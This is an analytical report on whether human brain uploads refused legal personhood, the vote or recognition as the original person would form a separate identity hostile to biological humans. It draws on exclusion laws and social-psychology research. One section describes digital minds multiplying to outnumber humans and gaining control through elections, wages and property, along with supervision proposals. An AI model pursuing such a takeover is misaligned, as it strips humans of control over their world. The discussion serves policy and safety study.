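# Denial of personhood and the formation of a separate upload identity

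## The question, and what it assumes about uploads

Mind uploading is a proposed way to transfer a human mind to a computer by scanning a person's brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it in software. Nobody has done it. If it became possible, biological humans would have to decide what the copies are, and might refuse to treat them as legal persons, as voters, or as the same people who were scanned. The question is whether uploads who were refused in these ways would come to see themselves as a separate people and turn against the humans who refused them. Because there are no uploads to study, the evidence has to come from human groups whose status other people denied.

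Suppose Joan, who is seventy and dying, has signed up for a brain scan. The technicians preserve her brain with chemicals, cut it into slices and image every slice, which destroys the brain. A year later, a computer runs an emulation built from the images. The upload remembers Joan's wedding and where she put the deeds to the house, loses its temper over the same things she did, and asks to keep her name, her house and her vote. The registrar has a death certificate on file. Joan's son, who stands to inherit, says that his mother died in the procedure and that a company now operates a very good likeness of her. Her husband talks to the upload every evening and does not know whether it is Joan.

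The question arises mainly because some people hope that emulated humans would be safer than newly designed AI, since they would keep their loyalty to humanity. O'Callahan (2013) was confident that a benevolent person who cares for humanity's welfare "will still do so after transcription". But if denying uploads personhood makes them hostile, that loyalty could disappear even if the copy is perfect, because the original Joan might also have turned against people who treated her that way.

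### What an upload is, and how far brain emulation has got

An upload here means a mind running on a computer, made by copying a particular person's brain in enough detail to reproduce their memory, character and thinking. A chatbot trained on a person's letters would not qualify, however well it imitated them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal processes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up something plausible, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

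Joan's death in the story follows from the scanning method. To see individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, researchers chemically fix a dead brain and slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a human brain would require perhaps 30 to 40 million sections, and says there are basic physical obstacles to getting the same detail from a living brain.

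As of late 2026, nobody can upload even a fly. In September, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and Google published the largest wiring map of a brain so far, a male fruit fly's, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, write that modelling it "remains out of reach". An upload also requires a working simulation of the mapped brain. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed in March that his company, Eon Systems, had achieved this with "91% behavior accuracy". According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the brain model in Eon's video only picked commands such as walking or grooming, and a pre-trained body model carried them out. A University of Washington team got a virtual fly body to walk even with a worm's wiring, and Eon's own head of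 engineering conceded, in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, according to the memo on the AI transition, and most brain models keep the strengths of their connections fixed, so they cannot learn. A Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but as The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November, it will train a single AI model on scans of roughly 100 people, so it will not copy any one person's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". According to the memo, much more capable AI could shorten the wait, though probably not to less than a year, because the tissue would still have to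 be cut and imaged.

The question assumes a technology that may be far off, and it assumes that the technology works well. The second assumption deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the hardest part to copy may be the rules by which a brain changes with experience. The memo suggests that small mistakes in those rules would produce someone recognisably like the original whose learning, emotional control and personality slowly drift, as they might under long-term medication. Such an upload would give Joan's son a better argument, and studies of human beings would be a poorer guide to how it will behave.

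Consciousness matters less for this purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out of their technical survey both consciousness and whether an emulation preserves a personality. Someone who doubts that the upload feels anything can still ask how it will behave when the registrar turns it away. If it works the way Joan's brain worked, the best available prediction is that it will behave as Joan would have.

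### Three things to refuse

Joan's upload made three requests, and people could turn down any one of them while granting the others.

The house depends on legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which lets someone own property, make contracts and sue. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin used the Amazon comedy series *Upload* to explore life without it. In the series, the company Horizen scans dying customers, who give up their personhood by accepting its terms of service. After that they cannot work for pay, own anything or go to court, even when Horizen breaks its own terms. Horizen owns whatever they create, and the living account holders can freeze, alter or delete them. Yet the account holders pay for the company of people they love, and treat the uploads as those people. A family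 can therefore accept an upload as the person they knew while the law classes the upload as somebody's data.

The right to vote is separate from legal personhood. In most countries a resident foreigner can buy a house and sue her neighbour but cannot vote in national elections. Joan's upload might likewise win the house without gaining the vote. Having the vote without personhood is rarer, since a state that regards someone as a thing is unlikely to let her vote, but people have gained the vote before other legal capacities. French women first voted in 1945, and until 1965 a husband could legally forbid his wife to take a job.

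Recognition of continuity means treating the upload as the same person as the one on the scanning table, with that person's name, marriage, property and past. *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) sets out several possible legal positions, and two of them show how separate continuity and personhood can be. If the law holds that the upload is the original, there is nothing to inherit, because the owner is still around to run her affairs. The law could instead treat the upload as something like the original's grown-up child, with the same surname, a different first name and full personhood from the start, but without the original's copyrights or seats on company boards. Under that second rule, Joan's upload could buy a house and perhaps vote as a new citizen, but she would not own Joan's house, and Joan's husband would be a widower.

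Of the three refusals, this last one has the fewest human parallels. Foreigners, slaves and married women have all lacked rights that others had, but hardly anyone has had to persuade the authorities that she is the person whose past she remembers. The nearest thing psychologists have studied is identity denial, in which other people tell someone that she does not belong to a group she regards as her own, as when strangers keep asking a native-born citizen where she really comes from. The word "upload" itself invites the dispute. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that saying one has "uploaded" a fly, rather than "modelled" it, implies that the thing in the computer in some sense *is* the fly. The definition above requires the copy to reproduce Joan's memory and character but leaves open whether the copy is Joan, so her son and the registrar can still dispute it.

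### Belonging, leaving and opposing

People who predict that uploads would "turn against" humanity tend to run several different states of mind together.

Group identification is how much someone sees a group as part of who they are, feels attached to it and values belonging to it. Joan's upload might join an association of uploads, pick up its jokes and come to care a lot about the other members. She could still feel human, just as many Scots feel strongly Scottish and are also comfortable being British.

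Disidentification means actively distancing oneself from a group one belongs to or could belong to. A lapsed Catholic who never thinks about the Church identifies with it weakly, but one who asks the bishop to remove her name from the baptismal register has disidentified. Uploads could disidentify from humans or from other uploads. One might object to being called human. Another might insist that she is Joan, a retired teacher, and has nothing in common with "those uploads", which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

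Someone can also leave a group without ill will. An emigrant who gives up her old passport and raises her children in another language may still wish her old country well. Hostility means wanting the other group to lose, or being willing to harm it, and distance alone does not produce it.

An oppositional identity is a group identity defined partly by rejecting the norms, institutions or claims of the dominant group. Hostility alone is not enough. A clerk who hates the aristocracy but longs for a title still accepts its ranking of people. Similarly, an upload who hates biological humans for denying her the right to marry and vote, but still wants both, accepts the value they place on those institutions. She would have an oppositional identity if she and other uploads began to see marriage and elections as things for biological humans, and to see uploads who take part in them as disloyal.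 An oppositional identity can also be peaceful. The Old Order Amish, who are pacifists, define themselves in large part by what they decline to share with the society around them.

### The hypothesis in five premises

The claim that refusal would push uploads into a separate identity, set against biological humanity, needs all of the following to hold.

1. The refusal is broad and lasting. One stubborn registrar gives Joan's upload a grievance and a reason to appeal. It is another matter if the courts, the bank and her old church all turn her away for years, and psychologists call unfair treatment of that kind pervasive. Some American states have already passed exclusion laws, statutes that bar artificial intelligence from legal personhood, and courts might or might not apply them to uploads.

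2. Uploads read the refusal as aimed at their group, and as unjust. Joan's upload could put it down to bad paperwork or to a greedy son. She could even agree with it. If Joan privately doubted, before the scan, that a copy would really be her, a faithful copy will have the same doubt. How far people regard worse treatment as justified is its perceived legitimacy.

3. They cannot escape the category. The researchers' term is permeability: how far a member of a low-status group can leave it, or win acceptance in the higher-status one. A scan that destroys the brain closes the way back into a body. It does not stop biological humans from accepting particular uploads as their own.

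4. There are other uploads to turn to. This may fail at the start for lack of hardware. The memo on the AI transition estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, so that one per cent of the world's projected stock at the end of 2027 could run about fifty people. Fifty uploads, perhaps on rival companies' servers, would have trouble forming much of a society.

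5. A stronger upload identity comes with a weaker human identity, or with hostility.

The first four premises describe circumstances in which a shared upload identity could plausibly form. The rejection-identification model is a well-known account in social psychology of how this might happen. According to the model, people who see lasting prejudice against their group identify more strongly with that group as a way of coping. This does not by itself imply that they drift away from the wider society or come to hate it, so premise 5 needs its own evidence. Most of what is alarming in the hypothesis depends on that premise.

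The hypothesis is also easy to overrate because it requires five premises to hold at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a four-in-five chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The premises are surely not independent. A refusal broad enough to satisfy the first would probably also make the category harder to escape, and links like this raise the combined probability. Even so, someone can consistently think each premise likely and the conclusion unlikely.

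The "or" in premise 5 covers two outcomes that would call for different responses. An upload who no longer feels human but bears no grudge might stop caring what happens to biological humans, so O'Callahan's volunteer could lose her benevolence without any conflict. An upload who is furious but still feels human is more likely to sue for her place on the electoral roll, and a state could settle with her by restoring it.

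## What biological humans might refuse uploads, and why

Nobody has refused an upload anything yet, so the evidence for premise 1, that the refusal would be broad and lasting, comes from how people treat things that resemble uploads. The most official evidence comes from the United States, where four states have passed exclusion laws, which deny legal personhood to nonhuman entities, since 2022. The legislators wrote these laws with rivers, cows and, more recently, chatbots in mind, not uploads.

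### The exclusion laws

In 2022, Idaho passed the first state law denying personhood to nonhumans. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, told a committee about an orangutan that had come to Florida with personhood from another country, and about a planned Texas brothel that was going to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman (2026), who reviewed recordings of the hearings for *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls such examples apocryphal. Nichols conceded that nobody was seeking personhood for nonhumans in Idaho, and described her bill as "proactive". She said the farm industry had brought the issue to her because it worried about rights for livestock. One senator said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The bill passed 50 to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022).

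North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that "attorneys and environmentalists" were using personhood as a weapon, citing a river in Brazil and an elephant in New York. He also wanted to exclude AI, but it was not his main worry. AI was the only subject when Tennessee passed its law in April 2026. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

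Most such bills have failed or stalled. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary from September, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and lists only those four as law. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in favour of its bill in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists the bill as dead on 14 May, after it had reached the Senate. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) records a third committee hearing in November 2025, and the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* still showed the bill in a House committee in August 2026. Neither Missouri nor Wisconsin had enacted a ban by September. The Regulatory Review found that legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had copied Utah's list of eleven categories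 to be denied personhood, which includes AI, weather and atmospheric gases.

The lopsided votes show that legislators find it easy to refuse personhood to machines, but the votes are weaker evidence of what the public thinks. Before the Utah committee voted, a student told it about a poll in which 60 per cent of Utahns supported a "rights of nature" approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. The committee still approved the bill overwhelmingly.

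The laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood case by case. They could last a long time because, as The Regulatory Review points out, none of them is set to expire. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged Utah's law in 2025, but a trial court dismissed the complaint, saying the dispute was not for a court to decide, and did not rule on whether the law was valid. Legislatures can still repeal these laws, and four states out of fifty do not amount to a broad refusal.

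### Would the wording cover an upload?

Tennessee law would probably refuse to recognise Joan's upload as a person. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarises an act that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any kind from the word "person" in the state's code, and Joan's upload is a program running on hardware. An earlier version of the act, described in LegiList's *SB 837* (2025), also defined a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate removed that definition. Her lawyer could therefore argue that Joan is a human being who now depends on software, much as she once depended on neurons, and that Tennessee has excluded the software without excluding her, though this argument would be hard to win.

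Idaho, North Dakota and Utah exclude "artificial intelligence" from personhood without defining it, so a court would have to decide whether Joan's mind is artificial. Engineers built the system that runs it, but nobody designed the mind itself, which developed as Joan grew up in a family and taught school for forty years. All three states also exclude inanimate objects, which plainly covers the server, but whether it covers the person running on it is open to the same argument.

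Differences in the wording of these laws could matter a great deal. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) says AI "shall not be granted personhood". If an upload of Joan is still Joan, she can reply that she isn't asking for a grant, because she has been a person since she was born. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) makes that reply harder because it forbids public bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI as well as to grant it. It also defines legal personhood to include the rights of companies as well as those of individuals, so a sympathetic judge could not give the upload a company's status as a compromise. Utah defines "human being" as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but uses the term only to exclude other members of a "taxonomic domain", which means other living things and probably doesn't include uploads.

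The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) shows why nobody should rely too heavily on a law's literal text. It says that "person" does not include "an animal", and humans are animals. Nichols had to fix the same slip in Idaho by adding the word "nonhuman". No court will read the North Dakota law as excluding humans, because the definition begins with "an individual" and the legislators' meaning is clear. Joan's upload could ask a judge to read the exclusion of AI just as generously, but evidence of the legislators' purpose might hurt her case. Thomsen (2023), in *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361*, told senators on behalf of a Christian family-policy group that the rights in question belong to "a living biological person". The law is also weaker than it looks. Liebman notes that legislators had removed an outright ban on granting personhood, leaving only a definition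 for use in reading other statutes.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has the broadest language. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. Read literally, this definition includes uploads. A lawyer might object that an emulation reproduces thinking rather than simulating it, but few judges would exclude uploads on that distinction alone.

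If the bill became law and covered Joan's upload, the state would treat her as nonsentient for all purposes. She could not be her husband's spouse, hold title to the house or a bank account, or sit on a company's board. Whatever she earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating her. She would have an "owner", which the bill defines to include anyone who controls or operates the system. If she injured somebody, her owner or user would be responsible, and nobody could hold her liable. The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1746* uses nearly the same definition and the same prohibitions. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have declared AI systems neither conscious nor self-aware and denied them marriage and other legal rights.

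Legislators could refuse uploads almost everything by accident, because a representative who votes against rights for robots is not thinking of an uploaded relative. They might also correct the mistake quickly, since the first uploads would probably have living relatives who vote.

### What existing law would do anyway

Joan's son can rely on existing law to exclude her upload. American states generally treat someone as dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped, and the technicians have cut Joan's brain into slices. Her death ends her marriage and passes her house to her heirs. The registrar can refuse to recognize the upload as Joan by leaving her death certificate on file. Courts can refuse to reverse a legal death even for a living biological human. In 2013 an Ohio judge told Donald Miller, who had reappeared after years away and was present in court, that he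 remained legally dead because the three-year limit for reversing his death ruling had passed.

Muzyka suggests that an upload could argue that if a prosthetic arm wired to the nervous system counts as part of someone's body, then a computer running her mind could count as a prosthetic brain, and the person would still be there. Muzyka thinks most lawyers today would answer that a human being must have a body and be biologically descended from human parents.

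The prosthesis argument also leads to strange results if the original survives. If the scan had left Joan in a coma, turning off her life support might count as suicide, euthanasia or throwing away a worn-out organ. If she woke up, recognising both Joans as the same wife would leave her husband married to two people. Muzyka considers keeping the upload paused until the original dies, or giving the upload a guardian for three to five years and then treating her as a separate adult. He points out that under the guardianship rule, the upload of a five-year-old would come of age while the child was ten.

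Muzyka describes a status between property and personhood that could be politically attractive. The law would protect uploads from harmful alteration, much as it protects livestock, without letting them run their own lives. He compares this status to the Roman category of the slave as a talking tool. An upload with this status would still have an owner, but would have less to complain about than one that a company could delete at will.

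Contract and copyright law could produce many of these refusals without any decision about uploads. Marinotti and Lubin's analysis in JURIST starts from the rule that the US Copyright Office registers only works created by a human being. A court in Shenzhen found stories written by an AI program original enough for copyright, but gave the rights to Tencent, which had created the program. If courts treated uploads the same way, someone else would own the rights to anything a novelist wrote after being uploaded.

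The contract she signed before the scan would make it worse. Under California law, as Marinotti and Lubin explain, a take-it-or-leave-it contract stands unless its terms are unconscionable in substance, meaning overly harsh or one-sided. To decide that, a court looks for harsh results to a person. A court that regards the upload as data will find that no person was harmed, so it will uphold the terms by which she gave up her personhood, and she will have no standing to complain. A judge could follow each step of this reasoning without feeling cruel, even though it is circular.

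Liebman describes two main theories of legal personhood, and either would leave room for uploads. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, such as a company or a ship. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties, so someone might hold some of them without the rest. But neither theory obliges a court to recognise uploads. American courts have so far rejected every claim to personhood for an animal, relying on dictionaries, history and what the framers of constitutions had in mind, and they have repeatedly told claimants to ask the legislature. Uploads would have a better case than animals, since they could claim to be the very humans the framers had in mind. Courts might well tell them to ask the legislature too, and in Idaho and Utah the legislature has already said no.

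### One vote per copy, or one vote between them

The objections to giving uploads the vote are much stronger than the objections to letting them keep their houses. Uploads could perhaps duplicate themselves before an election, which biological humans cannot do. This difference would remain even if everyone agreed that uploads were conscious, human and decent.

Suppose Joan's upload lives in a town where 10,000 other people vote, 5,400 for Smith and 4,600 for Jones. She votes for Jones, who loses by 5,400 to 4,601. If she had made 1,000 copies of herself the week before, all with her opinions, and all 1,001 of them could vote, Jones would get 5,601 votes and win by 201. If they had to share a single vote, each would have about 0.001 of a vote, and Jones would still lose by 5,400 to 4,601.

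The essay *3. Uploading* argues that uploads would resent second-class status as much as anyone else, so a society must either prevent uploading or give uploads rights as close to human rights as it can. To keep voting fair, the essay recommends one vote for each original biological individual. An upload inherits her original's vote and shares it with any copies. If the original is still alive, she shares it too, so a biological woman could lose half her vote by having herself scanned.

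One vote per copy treats each of the 1,001 as a full citizen, as each will feel she is. It also gives their neighbours a strong reason to forbid copying, or to take the vote away from uploads altogether. The rule is stable only if something else limits the number of copies.

Dividing one vote among the copies protects the neighbours but disadvantages the copies. In the first week this hardly matters, because 1,001 identical women with one vote get the outcome that one woman would have chosen. Twenty years later, some have changed jobs, religion and party. If 600 of them now support Jones and 401 support Smith, together they add only one-fifth of a vote to Jones's margin, less than a single ordinary voter would. None of them can change this, because it follows from how she came into existence.

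The divided vote also has a flaw that the essay does not address. If a company can copy an upload without her consent, it can strip her of nearly all her voting power by making a thousand copies of her.

A waiting period might work better than either rule. Parents of eight children eventually add eight voters to the roll, and nobody proposes that the siblings share one vote. People tolerate this because it takes eighteen years and because children disagree with their parents. Muzyka designed his guardianship of three to five years for a different problem, but it would at least stop anyone from creating a majority of voters the week before an election. A company with a large data centre could still create one by starting several years earlier.

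The danger of copies swinging an election is remote for the first uploads. By the memo's hardware estimate, running a thousand copies at human speed would take 10 to 40 million high-end chips, and there are cheaper ways to influence a council election. The objection becomes serious if the hardware gets thousands of times cheaper, which might happen over several decades.

### Owners, blame and power

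Even an upload who never copied herself might not be able to vote freely. Whoever runs the server could threaten to switch her off, or read her mind to find out how she voted. AI Frontiers raises the concern that one company could gain political power by creating large numbers of digital voters. The concern is reasonable, but it resembles an old argument for denying poor people the vote. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended property qualifications by arguing that men without property had no will of their own. Britain eventually gave such men a secret ballot and the vote. The equivalent for uploads would be to remove their owners' power over them, which requires giving uploads more legal personhood. Refusing them personhood because owners control them would therefore leave that control in place.

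Sponsors of the newer bills talk most about liability. Oklahoma's Cody Maynard told SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agreed that the makers of a program with personhood might argue that they were not responsible for what it did. This is a good argument against personhood for a chatbot with no money, but a much weaker one against personhood for uploads. A delivery driver is a legal person, and her employer still pays when she runs somebody over on the job. Courts could treat an upload's employer the same way. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom AI Frontiers cites, argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts would even help the law hold them accountable, since a system with assets has something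 to lose.

Some sponsors give reasons that changing liability rules would not address. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett cites the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, and says that being able to speak would not make a donkey human. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Maynard says that people created machines and must never raise them to the status of those they serve. Whether such beliefs count against Joan's upload depends on whether the upload is Joan. A believer who thinks it is Joan has good reason to defend her, while one who thinks Joan died may find the upload more offensive than a chatbot because it uses a dead woman's name.

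The most serious reason for refusal is that biological humans could lose control of the world they live in. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2021 chapter by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, sets out much of this argument. Digital minds could multiply quickly and outnumber humans, which would give them control of any democracy that let them vote. Cheap digital labour could also push human wages down to subsistence or below. And digital minds might need far fewer resources than humans to live equally good or better lives. Anyone who wanted to do the most good with a given amount of energy would then have a reason to use it for digital minds.

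This could happen without anyone being malicious. Uploads could share human values completely and still conclude that another million of their own kind deserved the electricity more than a few thousand biological humans did. Humans would have granted uploads rights for decent reasons, then lost power lawfully through elections, wages and property sales. *3. Uploading* is more pessimistic, because uploads would carry over human selfishness along with human kindness, and could also run faster, back themselves up and improve themselves. It therefore proposes forbidding most of these abilities or attaching conditions to them, such as loss of mental privacy, close supervision by a superior AI, or changes to the upload's own character. It also supports letting uploads vote, but an upload who had to submit her thoughts for inspection might reasonably still feel excluded.

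One good reply is that copying could hurt uploads before it hurt anybody else, because a thousand equally skilled copies competing for the same job would bid its pay down to the cost of running them. They would have little money left to buy up the world's assets. Another good reply is that refusing uploads rights does not remove their power. AI Frontiers notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status, and that refusing to recognise conscious systems might itself lead to conflict. The natural experiments later in this report cover how people have behaved when refused or given citizenship.

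One proposed compromise would give digital minds their own jurisdictions, with full political rights there and none in human territory. They could visit and trade as foreigners do. This would protect human control better than a divided vote, but it would make uploads a separate people by law, with their own government and border, even if they did not yet think of themselves as one.

### What people think of uploads

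Philosophers who have thought about uploading tend to side with Joan's son. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether mind uploading, with the brain replaced by a digital emulation, was survival or death. The survey had 1,785 participants, though not all of them answered every question. About 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death and about 27 per cent towards survival, while the rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

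That result bears on whether people would recognize an upload as the same person as the original, but hardly at all on whether they would recognize it as a person, since a philosopher who thinks Joan died can still regard the upload as a new person with full rights.

The general public's views are harder to determine. Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola found in 2025 that ordinary people were sceptical that human-like AI or whole-brain emulations could become conscious. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience survey of American adults, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 per cent supported banning it. These views are compatible, since someone may want to prevent sentient AI from existing but want it treated fairly if it does exist. But the survey questions were about sentient AI in general, and a respondent who pictured a talking robot might answer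 differently about a neighbour who had died and been uploaded.

Forecasts suggest that the public would be divided. In 2025, Caviola and Bradford Saad asked experts how citizens would respond within ten years of the first digital minds. The experts predicted that most citizens would accept that such minds existed, roughly half would support basic protection from harm, and about a third would also favour civil rights. These are guesses about a technology that does not yet exist, made by people who work on it and may overestimate how much others will care.

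A public split along those lines would be more likely to produce laws that vary by state than a uniform refusal. One state might restore Joan's name and house while Tennessee treated her as software. She could move between them faster than any human refugee, by having someone copy her file to a server across the border and delete the old one. But the company that runs her would have to agree, and in Tennessee she would have no right to insist.

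## The rejection-identification model and the survey behind it

If the refusals did turn out to be broad and lasting, Joan's upload would presumably be unhappy. It is less obvious that she would care more about other uploads, since people who suffer for belonging to a group sometimes try to leave it. The best-known reason to expect her to grow closer to other uploads is the rejection-identification model, which three American psychologists proposed in 1999 and tested with a survey of 139 African Americans.

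### One bigot and many

African Americans have higher self-esteem on average than European Americans, as Eccleston (2006) points out in *Attributions to discrimination and self-esteem*. Psychologists had long assumed that prejudice badly damages its targets' self-esteem. In 1950 Dorwin Cartwright wrote that "self-hatred and feelings of worthlessness" tend to come from membership in outcast groups, but later surveys did not support this.

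In 1989 Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major proposed what is now called the discounting account. On this account, a woman who fails to get a job can protect her self-esteem by blaming the interviewer's prejudice, because doing so discounts her own part in the failure. *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination* (Major, Quinton and McCoy, 2002) describes two early experiments on the idea. In one, women received criticism from a man. Those who knew he held sexist views blamed prejudice more readily and felt less depressed than those who thought he was liberal. In the other, Black students received negative feedback from a White student. Their self-esteem fell by 0.47 points if they believed the White student could not see them and rose by 0.06 points if they believed the student could, but the difference was not statistically significant.

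Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, accepted that blaming prejudice might protect someone who has met what they call a "lone bigot". If one registrar refuses Joan's upload, she can decide that he is a fool and try the next county. This comforts her only if she expects the next registrar to be different. If she expects the same from every official, bank and landlord, then blaming prejudice for today's refusal also means expecting more refusals that she can do little to prevent.

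They also doubted that prejudice is a purely external cause. Discrimination involves a target as well as a bigot, and the target's group membership stays with her in every situation. Branscombe and Schmitt pursued this in two studies in which people imagined being rejected either for a wholly external reason or because of bias against their gender. They argued that blaming prejudice does not place the cause entirely outside oneself.

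Later experiments fit the distinction between discrimination by one bigot and by many. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014) pools 54 experimental results from 2,640 people. When researchers led people to think that discrimination was general, well-being fell by a quarter of a standard deviation. People who blamed discrimination for one particular setback felt, on average, no better or worse than people who blamed themselves, which does not support the discounting account.

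### From rejection to belonging

In the rejection-identification model, a member of a devalued group comes to attribute many of her disappointments to prejudice, expects more of it, and sees the pattern as rejection by the people who hold most of the power. This hurts her, as exclusion generally does. In one experiment that Branscombe and colleagues cite, even the silent treatment lowered people's self-esteem and sense of control. But people need to belong somewhere, so if the dominant group rejects her, she can invest more in her own group. Belonging there then restores some of the well-being that rejection took away.

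The last step has some independent support. *Basque Ethnic Identity and Collective Empowerment* cites a meta-analysis in which people with a stronger ethnic identity had somewhat higher well-being. The correlation was weak, at .17, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation in well-being between people.

In the rejection-identification model, identifying with a group gives people some comfort but does not make prejudice itself hurt less. Branscombe and colleagues tested whether perceived prejudice had a weaker link with well-being among people who identified strongly, and found no significant difference. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination* summarises a review of later studies, which found no significant effect of this kind in 46 per cent of its samples.

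The idea that people who face prejudice turn towards their own group comes from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in Britain in the 1970s. They held that people draw part of their self-regard from the groups they belong to, and therefore want those groups to compare well with others. Members of a low-status group can try to leave it, change the comparison, for example by giving more weight to what the group does well, or work together to improve the group's position. Tajfel expected people who recognised the majority's prejudice to identify more with their own group. Branscombe and colleagues added that this identification is also a way of coping, so it should affect self-esteem and mood.

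The model has a second branch, based on a less comforting prediction from the same theory. Prejudice threatens the standing of a group that people value, and people tend to disparage whoever threatens it. This branch therefore leads from perceived prejudice to hostility towards the dominant group. In the model, comfort from one's own group and hostility towards the other are separate results of the same experience, and the comfort does not depend on the hostility.

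### When the model should apply

The pervasiveness of discrimination affects whether people turn to their group, as well as how much it hurts them. Branscombe and colleagues cite work from 1998 in which people responded as individuals when they faced discrimination from isolated individuals, but collectively when they faced it from several members of the other group.

Perceived legitimacy matters because someone who thinks she deserves her treatment will not see it as prejudice. In a 1993 experiment by Crocker, Cornwell and Major, a man rejected women of different weights. The overweight women blamed their weight rather than his personality, and felt worse than women of average weight. Major and colleagues explain this by noting that many people, including many overweight people, think a person can change their weight. They add that people may hold someone responsible for a condition she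 cannot now change if she brought it on herself. This could be a problem for Joan's upload, because Joan signed the consent form. Other people may tell the upload that she knew the risks, and she may partly agree. A copy that a company made without permission would not have these doubts.

Major and colleagues surveyed 258 undergraduate women and similarly found that those who believed more strongly that the world is just reported less discrimination against themselves (a correlation of −.23) and against women generally (−.25).

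Permeability matters because a person who might still get into the better-treated group has a reason not to commit to the worse-treated one. Even a very small chance of entry may be enough to have this effect. In a 1990 experiment that Major and colleagues describe, the higher-status group admitted only 2 per cent of lower-status people, but lower-status people still preferred trying to get in individually to acting together. The belief that individuals can rise also seems to affect whether people see prejudice. Black and Latino students who held this belief more strongly were less likely to say they had suffered ethnic discrimination.

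This matters for the uneven refusal that seemed likely in the previous section. If a few states recognised uploads, or a few well-connected uploads got their names and houses back, the rest might keep applying for years. They could be miserable without forming a separate identity.

### What the 139 participants answered

Branscombe and colleagues recruited about half their participants from an introductory psychology course, for credit, and the rest through the Black Student Union, local churches and other mainly African American organisations. An African American man ran the study. Participants who gave their age were 17 to 49 years old, with an average age of 22. People who join a Black Student Union probably already identify with other Black people more than most, and the average identification score was high, at 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 4. That left less room for perceived prejudice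 to increase it.

To measure how pervasive each person thought prejudice was, the researchers wrote ten scenarios with help from African Americans they had interviewed about their own experiences. Each scenario described a setback that prejudice might or might not explain. Participants circled a percentage from 0 (due to other factors) to 100 ("completely due to racial prejudice").

Participants were most suspicious of an estate agent who shows a buyer houses only in exclusively Black areas (an average of 82 per cent), followed by a waiter who serves everyone else first (72), a manager who says a flat has already gone (68) and officials who keep sending a loan applicant to another office (about 66). They were somewhat less suspicious of a White man or woman who turns down a date (63), a maximum fine for driving slightly too fast (61) and a club that is taking no new members (60). They were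 least sure about a failed job application (54), an officer who won't cancel a parking ticket (48) and a boss who criticises their work (47). The overall average was 62, but individuals varied widely, from 11 to 97.5.

A second measure covered the past with two statements, one about being "a victim of society because of my race" and one about missing opportunities that other people had. To measure identification, participants answered fourteen questions about their attachment to their ethnic group and their sense of belonging in it. Another ten questions were about hostility to Whites. The measure of personal well-being combined a standard self-esteem questionnaire with reports of how often participants felt sad, weary or helpless. Collective well-being meant being glad to belong to one's social groups and feeling like a worthy member of them.

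The researchers also asked 34 other Black students how legitimate the ten outcomes would be if racial prejudice had caused them. The average rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 (very illegitimate) to 5 (very legitimate). This confirmed that African Americans were a suitable group for testing the model, because they regarded such treatment as unjust. For the same reason, the survey cannot show what happens when people think their treatment is fair, which is one of the cases that matter for uploads.

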